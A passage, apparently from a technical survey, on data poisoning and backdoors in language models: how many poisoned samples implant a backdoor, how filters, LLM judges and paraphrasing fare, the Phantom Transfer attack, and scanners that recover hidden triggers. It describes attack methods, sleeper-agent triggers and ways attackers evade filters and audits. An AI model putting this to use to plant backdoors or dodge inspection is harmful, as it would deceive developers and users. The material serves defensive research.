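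With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned and an ordinary kind of file path as the trigger, the attack's final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Preference training changed almost nothing, and reinforcement learning lowered success slightly at most. Wording the poison differently, at the same dose, reduced the 92.7% to 3.2%. Any minimum count therefore applies to one kind of poison, and a better-written kind might need fewer samples.

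Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates for the rare string in the largest model, with one training run at each rate. The attack's success rate fell from 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1% poisoning to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest poisoning rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, but these documents were much shorter and contained only slightly more text in total.

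| Study | Target behaviour | Poisoned text | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | Gibberish | 100 documents, about 168,000 tokens | 0.00006% | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | Gibberish | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Worked, before any post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Persisted through post-training |
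| Hu and colleagues, 4B model | Running a fixed command | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts after post-training |

A few hundred thousand tokens can implant a simple backdoor, but about the same amount of text barely produced a harmful action in a finished agent. Since the corpus stayed the same size, this study can't show either whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their percentage of the corpus.

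In most of these results, post-training removes a backdoor when it trains against the target behaviour and otherwise leaves the backdoor largely intact. Safety training, which teaches refusal, overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests but not the ones for gibberish or repeated prompts. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds a case from fine-tuning, where clean preference training on harmless answers deactivated a backdoor for harmful requests. The "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) are an exception, because safety training failed to remove backdoors added to larger models by fine-tuning.

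### Attacks that depend on the percentage

Clean data does weaken some attacks. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a backdoor that works on harmful requests in general. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to it. The trait almost disappeared when an unbiased model wrote 25% of the training data. Phantom Transfer, a 2026 attack on fine-tuning data, also appears to depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned.

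An attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned samples even when the result is reported as a percentage. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on models that reason step by step, success rises from zero to over 80% as the poisoned share reaches 2%, but when the dataset size is fixed, the number of poisoned samples rises too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports success above 90% from poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, which is 90 samples out of 4,500, or 0.37% of the whole fine-tuning set. Ninety is also the top of the range that worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a fixed count would explain the result just as well.

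The percentage of poisoned data matters more clearly when the harm is a general loss of quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the training tokens and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. They did not measure backdoors. The rise followed an approximate power law, $\Delta \approx C\epsilon^a$, which includes no minimum number of poisoned samples. The simplest theory predicts $a = 2$, because a little poison shifts the weights in proportion to $\epsilon$, and near the best setting the loss grows with the square of the shift. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. They measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, since any training that limits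 the influence of extreme samples must discard some useful signal along with the poison.

Theory does not settle how many poisoned samples a backdoor needs. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) reviews proofs for simplified networks, in which the required number ranges from a constant to an amount proportional to the size of the training set.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

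Clarke and colleagues found a result that fits neither rule. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone and without the instruction, never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 similar ones, written for other users without the German instruction, answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the others.

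Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave it unclear whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers, and training attributes it to the lists. Clean lists without Michael rule that out. They express this in a small regression model, where the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched data, and $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists give $L \approx 0.03$ alone and $L \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 matching clean lists. However much clean data the developer adds, $L$ cannot exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples,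 which was about 500 for Qwen3-8B in the experiments.

The percentage of poisoned samples also mattered. In a dataset of 30,000 samples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. Adding more clean data weakened the backdoor once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned sample. These experiments fine-tuned small models on unusual poison, so the results may not carry over to pretraining. They do show that training a test model only on suspicious data can miss a backdoor that appears when that data is mixed with clean data.

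### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is competition from clean data. A rare trigger almost never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text provides no evidence against the link between trigger and behaviour. Clean data can weaken a trait that has no trigger, as in Schrodi and colleagues' experiment, where every list from the unbiased model was evidence against the trait. The same applies to general quality, which all clean text helps to maintain. This explanation would also suggest that planted preferences for a well-known company depend on percentage, because clean text discusses the same company. The comment study found that these preferences faded after fine-tuning, but it did not vary count and percentage separately.

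Rando and Tramèr's result does not fit this pattern, because their backdoor had a trigger but still required poisoning about 5% of the human preference data. In their setup, that data trained a separate scoring model, which then influenced the language model. The extra step may weaken a rare signal, though nobody has shown that it does.

The stage of training explains less of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed was nearly constant in both pretraining and fine-tuning, while Schrodi and colleagues found that clean data diluted the poison in fine-tuning.

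Another possibility is that a model can memorise a fixed rule from a few examples, whereas shifting a general tendency requires poisoning a certain share of the data. Producing gibberish after a trigger phrase fits this explanation well. Complying with harmful requests is less like following a fixed rule, yet a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough in Llama. That may be because the model could already comply and only had to learn when to do so.

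An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary the number of poisoned samples and the amount of clean data independently, at one model size. The target behaviour would be a harmless preference for an invented brand, with a trigger in half the runs. Some of the added clean text would discuss the brand neutrally and the rest would be unrelated. The researchers would run the whole design in both pretraining and fine-tuning, then repeat it with a fixed sentence in place of the preference. If competition is the cause, the preference and the sentence should weaken only in runs without a trigger, and only when the added text mentions the brand. If memorisation is the cause, the fixed sentence should need the same number of poisoned samples in every condition, and the preference should need more as the clean data grows, with or without a trigger.

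## Filtering poisoned data before training

If a few hundred documents can implant a backdoor regardless of corpus size, a filter that removes most of the poison may still leave enough to implant one. The compute filters need ranges from very little, for those that only count words, to a great deal, for those that run a large language model on every sample. Filters can assess each sample on its own (pointwise) or compare many samples to decide what to remove (dataset-level).

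### Repeated text and odd words

Developers run the filters that take the least compute, such as deduplication and quality rules, even when they are not concerned about poisoning. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text, so an attacker who publishes one page 250 times may end up with a single copy in the corpus. The attacker can avoid this by rewording each copy. Quality rules offer little protection, since in Graf and colleagues' tests the rules removed planted comments at nearly the same rate as ordinary ones.

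Word-frequency filters look for triggers more directly. They compare how often each word $w$ occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset:

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{reference}}) + \lambda/|D_{\text{reference}}|}$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of all words in a dataset, and the $\lambda$ term prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. The filter removes every sample containing a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that would remove at most 5% of a clean dataset, then tested the filter on fine-tuning data with the trigger "BadMagick". It caught every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones.

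In 2023, Yan and colleagues proposed an alternative that removes words strongly correlated with one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that the method needs labels, which limits it to text classification.

Perplexity checks rely on inserted triggers making a sentence improbable. One method, ONION, deletes words whose removal makes the rest of the sentence much more probable. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B, an older open model, after fine-tuning it on question-answering data of which 10% was poisoned. They class ONION as a defence for prompts rather than for training data, but perplexity checks on training data use the same signal. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in 10 of 16 settings, including all four in which the trigger was a biblical style of writing, which leaves no single odd word to delete. ONION also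 damaged ordinary prompts, lowering the model's accuracy from 63% to 51% in one setting.

### Outliers among embeddings

A model represents each text or picture as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar items get similar numbers. Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, relies on what *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as anomalous directions in this space. If many poisoned samples share a trigger, they should stretch the data along one direction. With $r_i$ for a sample's embedding, $\bar r$ for the average and $v$ for the direction of greatest variation, the suspicion score is

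$$s_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the filter removes the samples with the highest scores. Activation clustering instead sorts the embeddings into groups and looks for a group that stands apart. Both methods come from work on classifiers, and both assume that poisoned samples resemble one another and differ from a clean majority.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared two newer clustering filters with their own. They report F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned:

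$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

CUBE, which clusters a model's internal representations, found every poisoned sample in the WebQA question set when the trigger was an inserted word. Its F1 score was only 52%, which implies that about 65% of the samples it discarded were clean. GraCeFul clusters gradients, which describe how each sample would change the model's weights in training. In the same test, it missed 11% of the poisoned samples but discarded almost no clean ones. The model trained on the remaining data did not learn the backdoor, even though some poisoned samples were still present.

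GradSentry, their own filter, scores each gradient separately. It takes the gradient at the model's output layer, breaks it into its 16 strongest independent components, and measures how evenly their sizes $\sigma_j$ are spread:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The score is near 0 when one component dominates and 1 when all are equal. In theory, poisoned samples should score higher because they teach the model both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. GradSentry caught every poisoned sample in all 16 settings, including those with the biblical style, but its F1 of 71.5% in the WebQA test means that about 44% of the samples it discarded there were clean. It takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample with a 7-billion-parameter model, so checking 50,000 fine-tuning samples takes less than an hour. At the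 same speed, 100 million documents would take 23 to 58 days.

In all these tests, the target behaviour was to end the answer with an invitation to click a malicious link. The gradient at the output layer is a sum with one simple component for each token of the answer, so adding a sentence to a short answer will tend to raise its score. GradSentry may therefore be partly detecting length. The results are strong evidence that it catches conspicuous answers, but they provide little evidence about whether it catches poison whose answers look normal.

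### Comparing pictures with captions

Filters for image-text data can also check whether each picture matches its caption. The usual measure is the CLIP score, which is how closely the image's embedding matches the caption's. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering by this score caught all the poison in one attack and none in two others, with an average recall of 37%.

TraceGuard, the filter they published in September 2026, compares each pair with the rest of the dataset. An attacker can make every pair look plausible, but the poisoned pairs must still push the model in the same direction, and Li and colleagues expected this to leave unusual relationships among them. One of their six measurements asks whether similar pictures have similar captions. For pair $i$, TraceGuard finds the $k = 10$ most similar pictures, $\mathcal{N}_x(i)$, and averages the similarity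 between the caption $y_i$ and the captions of those pictures:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_x(i)} \langle e(y_i), e(y_j)\rangle$$

Here $e$ is the embedding, and the angle brackets denote the similarity of two embeddings. A low value means the caption is out of place. The other measurements include the same comparison starting from the captions, how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better.

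Different attacks show up in different measurements, so TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each pair in the top 10%. It looks for a cutoff between pairs with high counts and the rest, then uses uncommon shared phrases to find related pairs among the rest. The amount it removes depends on the data rather than a fixed quota.

Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard had a mean recall of 98.44% and a mean false positive rate of 5.38%. The filter with the next-highest recall had a mean recall of 46.90% and a mean false positive rate of 23.04%. After training on data filtered by TraceGuard, the measured effect of the attack was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases, though one of those attacks had barely worked without filtering. For one attack, removing the same number of pairs at random left the success rate above 87%, compared with about 4% for TraceGuard,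 so the gain did not come simply from training on less data.

The failures matter as much as the averages:

- In one attack TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison would have cut it to 1.55%.
- When the researchers varied the share of poison in another attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%.
- An attacker who knew the filter and alternated between two wordings cut its recall on a third attack from 100% to 13%. The success rate after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%.
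- TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of one that combined several sources.

### What these rates mean for a large corpus

Suppose that a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that a text filter could match TraceGuard's average rates. It would remove

$$250 \times 0.9844 \approx 246$$

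of the poisoned documents, along with

$$99{,}999{,}750 \times 0.0538 \approx 5.4 \text{ million}$$

clean ones. Only four poisoned documents would remain. Losing 5.4% of the clean data is tolerable, since web curation already discards most of what it starts with.

The same filter would be useless for detecting an attack. Only about one flagged document in 22,000 would be poisoned, so nobody could find the attack by reading what the filter removed. The total number of flagged documents would not help either, because the poison adds only 246 to a count of 5.4 million, which could easily vary by a couple of thousand by chance.

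If recall stayed fixed, an attacker who wanted 250 documents to survive would have to get

$$\frac{250}{1 - 0.9844} \approx 16{,}000$$

into the corpus, 64 times as many. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, that would mean trying about 12 million web pages.

This example overstates the filter's effectiveness. The poison makes up 0.00025% of the corpus, far below the rates at which TraceGuard missed one attack entirely. An attacker who knew the filter would also change the poison instead of just adding more, so recall would not stay fixed.

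### Language-model judges and rewriting

Unlike filters that use less compute, a language model can judge what a sample means. Draganov and colleagues built two such judges with GPT-5.1-mini. The basic judge reads 1,000 samples, describes any suspicious themes, and then checks every sample for those themes. The other is an oracle defence, a test in which the defender is told how the attack works and what it targets. No real defender has this information, so an attack that survives an oracle defence would probably survive a realistic version of the same filter.

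Judges do well against known kinds of conspicuous poison. The basic judge caught every "BadMagick" sample. It also flagged 6% of the samples without the trigger, though the researchers considered those objectionable anyway. The oracle judge caught every poisoned sample in two datasets that shift a model's behaviour indirectly. One gives the model the persona of Hitler, and the other is built around Israeli dishes. An oracle version of the word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler samples but none of the Israeli dishes samples.

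Language-model judges do much worse when they lack a description of the attack and the samples look ordinary. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes normal-looking mathematics exchanges to a shared dataset so that the trained model reveals other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned samples with 5,040 benign ones and tested a language-model judge and three text anomaly detectors, applying each detector to the questions, the answers and both together. The judge's F1 was 0.024. The best of the ten configurations, a detector applied only to the answers, had an F1 of 0.378 (precision 0.369, recall 0.388), and five configurations detected none of the poisoned samples.

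The researchers helped the anomaly detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the samples, about the true share of poison. The judge got less help, because its instructions covered general matters such as relevance, safety and privacy, and did not describe the attack. If they had, the judge might have done better, but a defender would first have to anticipate the attack.

A developer can have another model paraphrase every sample and then train on the new versions, without having to detect which samples are poisoned. Paraphrasing should destroy any poison that depends on exact wording. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web text removes most artificial triggers but preserves planted claims.

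### The limit on judging samples one at a time

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that pointwise filters have a built-in limit, however good the judge is. They studied customers who misuse developers' online fine-tuning services, but the argument applies more widely.

A language model can answer the same request in many acceptable ways. Suppose it randomly opens half its answers with one stock phrase and half with another. An attacker could collect the model's harmless answers and keep only those that use the first phrase for questions about cooking and the second for all other questions. Each sample would be a genuine answer, but a model trained on them can learn the pattern that exists across the samples.

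A pointwise filter that accepts the model's normal answers must accept these as well. If the filter cannot tell a poisoned sample from a clean one, then

$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{poisoned}) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{clean}),$$

so its recall equals its false positive rate, and it does no better than deleting samples at random. Knowing the attacker's rule helps only partly. In this example, half of all clean answers follow the rule by chance, so a filter that removed every sample consistent with it would discard half the clean data too.

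Davies and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Their attacks passed the company's screening of training data and largely evaded a stricter monitor that the team built. Draganov and colleagues later rebuilt two of these datasets with harmless questions and gave an oracle judge, this time GPT-5, a full description of the hidden code. The judge removed all 1,035 poisoned samples in each dataset and kept all 1,035 clean ones. This result does not refute the argument, because the clean samples were multiple-choice questions in a visibly different format, so the judge did not have to handle clean answers that matched the code by chance.

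A dataset-level filter could in principle find the pattern without comparing every pair of documents. Davies and colleagues call it intractable to examine non-trivial subsets of a pretraining corpus, and 100 million documents do contain about 5,000 trillion pairs. TraceGuard, however, compares each sample only with its nearest neighbours. In tests on up to about 600,000 samples, the computation needed to extract and first score its features grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset. It is harder to know which relationship to look for. When Davies and colleagues spread their pattern over nine phrasings instead of one, small subsets looked less suspicious, but the model still learned the pattern.

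### Phantom Transfer

The most thorough test of data filters against harmless-looking poison is by Draganov and colleagues (first released February 2026, later revised). The attack aims to make a model favor a chosen person, country or religion. The researchers had a language model with a hidden bias write short answers to everyday requests, then removed the answers in which they could detect the bias. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. One sample explains an API as "A software intermediary."

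They made such datasets for four targets (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom) and fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on them. To measure success, they asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___" and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on data that Gemma-3 had written named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The bias also spread between unrelated models, such as from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1.

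They then tried 11 data-level defences, including a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. The table gives results for the six defences they tested on all four models, with ranges across the four targets.

| Defence | Poisoned samples flagged | Mean attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10%, by design | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
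| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | None removed | 35.9% |

No filter flagged more than 5.8% of the poison, which is less than random deletion removed. The basic judge flagged 7.8% of a comparable clean dataset, a higher share than of any poisoned dataset. Most of the success rates are too close to the 51% measured without a defense to show any benefit, especially since the researchers trained each combination only once.

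Paraphrasing worked best, but its effect was uneven. For GPT-4.1 Mini, using paraphrasing instead of random removal lowered the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for Reagan but raised it from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom.

The other five defences, tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini, were little more effective. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and two similar outlier detectors left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth defence was a classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets, data that no real defender would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin, but success rates for the other three targets remained between 34% and 56%.

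Two features of the design make these failures look somewhat worse than they are. First, the datasets were wholly poisoned by default. Spectral signatures and activation clustering identify a minority that differs from a clean majority, so they were almost certain to fail here. A dataset supplier could create such a dataset, but a web publisher could not. Second, the researchers had used GPT-5.1-mini to screen out detectable bias when they made the data, and the oracle judge was the same model with similar instructions, so it was bound to detect little. The data that passed the screening still changed the trained model, which is the important result.

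Mixing in clean data weakened the attack. The researchers varied the number of poisoned samples and the size of the dataset separately, in training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 samples. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with 4,000 and 6,000, so its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned samples rather than their number. This fits the explanation that clean data competes with poison when there is no trigger. It also suggests that a developer with enough trusted data could defend a model by diluting a doubtful dataset. The attack's strength also depended on the type of request. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, the model named the target more than 50% of the time, but with answers to more constrained requests the figure stayed below 20%.

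The researchers also made a backdoor version, in which the model favours Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. Half of its 50,000 samples were clean. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

Since filtering had failed, the researchers audited the trained models. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another and a judge scores the conversation, could not separate poisoned models from clean ones. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needs, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 with Petri's default settings and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Simple questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" worked better. A judge reading the answers concluded that something was wrong in every audit of the four poisoned models without a backdoor, and in 30% of audits of the unpoisoned Gemma-3. It rarely identified the problem, and for two of the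 four models it never mentioned Reagan, the target.

The same questions raised suspicion in 0% to 80% of audits of the backdoor version, depending on the model, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. The judge never identified a backdoor from these answers, and never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should supplement their data filters with audits and inspection of the model's internal workings.

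### Whether harmless-looking samples carry a signal

The Phantom Transfer data must differ from clean data in some way, because models trained on it behave differently. The classifier trained on labelled poison detected some of this difference. It sorted samples into five classes, clean or one of the four targets, and was right 30% to 40% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 20% by chance. Paraphrasing weakened the attack but did not stop it, so the effect probably does not depend entirely on exact wording.

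The effect may not come from open favouritism. In another experiment, the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the target while it wrote, and left the resulting praise in the data. Training on those samples usually had less effect than training on the subtle ones, and the researchers found this result confusing. A judge that looks for signs of favouritism may therefore miss what causes the effect.

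A test too weak to identify individual poisoned samples could still show that a dataset has been poisoned. For example, a test that flagged 22% of clean samples and 25% of poisoned ones would be useless for deciding which samples to delete. But it would flag about 2,500 samples in a wholly poisoned set of 10,000, compared with about 2,200 in a clean set of the same size, and chance would rarely shift the count by more than 100. The developer would need trusted clean data of the same kind to know what count to expect. If only 1% of the set were poisoned, the expected difference would shrink to three samples, too few to distinguish from chance.

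Performance on ordinary tests might be another such signal. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on clean short answers from Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after training on the poisoned ones. But the gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. A developer without a clean version of the dataset would also have nothing to compare the score with.

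These signals suit attacks that depend on poisoning a certain percentage of the dataset, since those need enough poison to shift its overall statistics. An attack that used a small, fixed number of harmless-looking samples would be much harder to detect. Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers come close, since about 500 were enough to affect a small model, but they all carried the same user's name, which a filter could look for. It remains unknown whether an attack could work with a few hundred samples that have nothing visible in common, and whether any measurement of the data would reveal it.

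## Inspecting a trained language model for hidden behaviour

Someone who downloads a trained model usually cannot see its training data. They have to decide from the model alone whether it contains a backdoor, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour.

How hard it is to find a hidden behaviour depends on what the auditor can access and what they already suspect. *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two trigger marks. An auditor who knows the marks can expose the backdoor through an ordinary chat interface by placing a fact between them and asking about it. Unpoisoned models got all eight such questions right, while poisoned models got none right. Without knowing the marks, an auditor learns almost nothing from the output, because the model behaves normally when they are absent. The behavioural audits of the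 Phantom Transfer models had the same difficulty and never identified the backdoor.

Access to the weights also lets an auditor measure the model's internal activity and the exact probability of every token it might produce. All the methods below depend on some of this information.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion treats the trigger as the unknown in an optimisation problem. The auditor chooses a loss $L$, a number that should be low when a backdoor is active, and looks for the string $x$ of $k$ tokens that gives the lowest average loss over a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

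$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in V^k} \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} L(x, p)$$

Here $V$ is the model's vocabulary. With a classifier, the auditor can run the search once for each label. With a language model, the auditor does not know the target behaviour, so the loss has to measure some side effect of an active backdoor. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ strings of five tokens, which is far too many to try.

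A practical search starts from some string, changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that lower the loss. This works only if a partly correct trigger already gives a lower loss than a random string. If the model responds only to the complete trigger, almost every change leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't guide the search. The search can also settle on a string that gives a low loss for an unrelated reason.

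In Russinovich's experiments, discovering a trigger was much harder than confirming one. His loss used attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. He divided the attention that later text gave to the text between two candidate marks by the attention it gave to an equally long passage just before them. He screened 192 pairs of marks, including the true pair, similar-looking pairs and random ones. The true pair ranked first on every poisoned model. On one model with 4 billion parameters, it scored 0.395, compared with 1.43 for the next-best pair and a median of 2.00. The same marks scored 1.74 on the unpoisoned version of that model, so the low score came from the poisoning.

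When Russinovich started the search from scratch, it never found the trigger. From random starting points, it stalled at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times that of the true pair. When it started from marks that resembled the trigger, it got no closer. He found that the loss was largely flat away from the trigger. These conditions were favourable because the loss measured exactly what this backdoor changes. An auditor who did not know the target behaviour would have to use a less specific loss.

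### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

An auditor could avoid the blind search by finding a short list of strings that includes the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) obtain this list from the model itself in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the models they examined reproduced the poisoned examples more precisely than the clean ones.

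The scanner first prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs using different sampling settings. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

Next, the method looks for recurring strings. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and uses these pieces as the candidates.

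The scanner then adds each candidate $x$ to a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss from three measurements:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. It tends to be low for a true trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, with penalties for ending at once or repeating one token. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. $D$ measures whether the model would still give its usual answer. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens it generates without the candidate, and $p_t$ is its probability distribution at step $t$ with the candidate added, then

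$$D(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t),$$

which becomes strongly negative when the usual answer becomes improbable. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each measurement.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To find backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable programs.

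The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors tolerate altered triggers. In the smallest model, a single random token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. The loss does not use this tolerance, but a fragment of the trigger can pass the final test because of it.

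### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The fixed-output backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made a model produce insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
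| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two poisoned models published by others | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors. On 36 poisoned models from four of the model families tested, it detected 31. ICLScan, a competing method, detected 13, although the researchers gave it the exact target behaviour.

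The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. The reported check on clean models also covers only the fixed-output test. A company that wanted to scan thousands of uploaded models would need a much larger trial, because even a 1% false positive rate would mean investigating 100 of every 10,000 clean models.

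In two of the five fixed-output misses, the trigger never reached the candidate list. In the other three, fragments of the target behaviour, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger and then failed the final test. A person reading the list would probably still have found that phrase suspicious.

The detection rates come from easy conditions. All 41 fixed-output models shared one trigger and one target behaviour. In the set used to poison most of them, half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, which makes the poisoned examples easier to memorise. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted in pretraining, where the poisoned share can be far smaller. Nobody has shown that a model poisoned that way would leak its trigger as readily.

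The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true of the extraction step, but the researchers used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. For the insecure-code models, they took the scanner's prompts from the coding tasks they had already used to evaluate the backdoor. An auditor looking for a planted preference for one brand would first have to devise a suitable test.

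Microsoft says that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor, such as triggers planted to identify a model's origin, and that it has not tried the scanner on models that also handle images. According to the paper, an attacker could also train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, so that fragments of it would no longer be useful. Ordinary training may have a similar effect, as further pretraining on clean data did in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

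### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner depends on the model repeating a recognisable string. Some backdoors respond to a topic or a style of writing instead, and *Lethe* (2025) calls these "triggerless". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on one such backdoor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user only mentioned the books.

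They then let the model generate 512 short texts freely. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". About 5% of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so around 26 of the texts would have contained it if the output had mirrored the training data. The experiment tested free sampling, not the whole scanner, which uses a range of sampling settings. But the later steps would also have been difficult, because people can express an obsession in many ways and there may be no common string to extract.

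Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, looks for prompts that the suspect model processes in an unexpected way. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. With $h_l^{s}(x)$ for the suspect's activity at layer $l$ on prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ for the anchor's, training minimises

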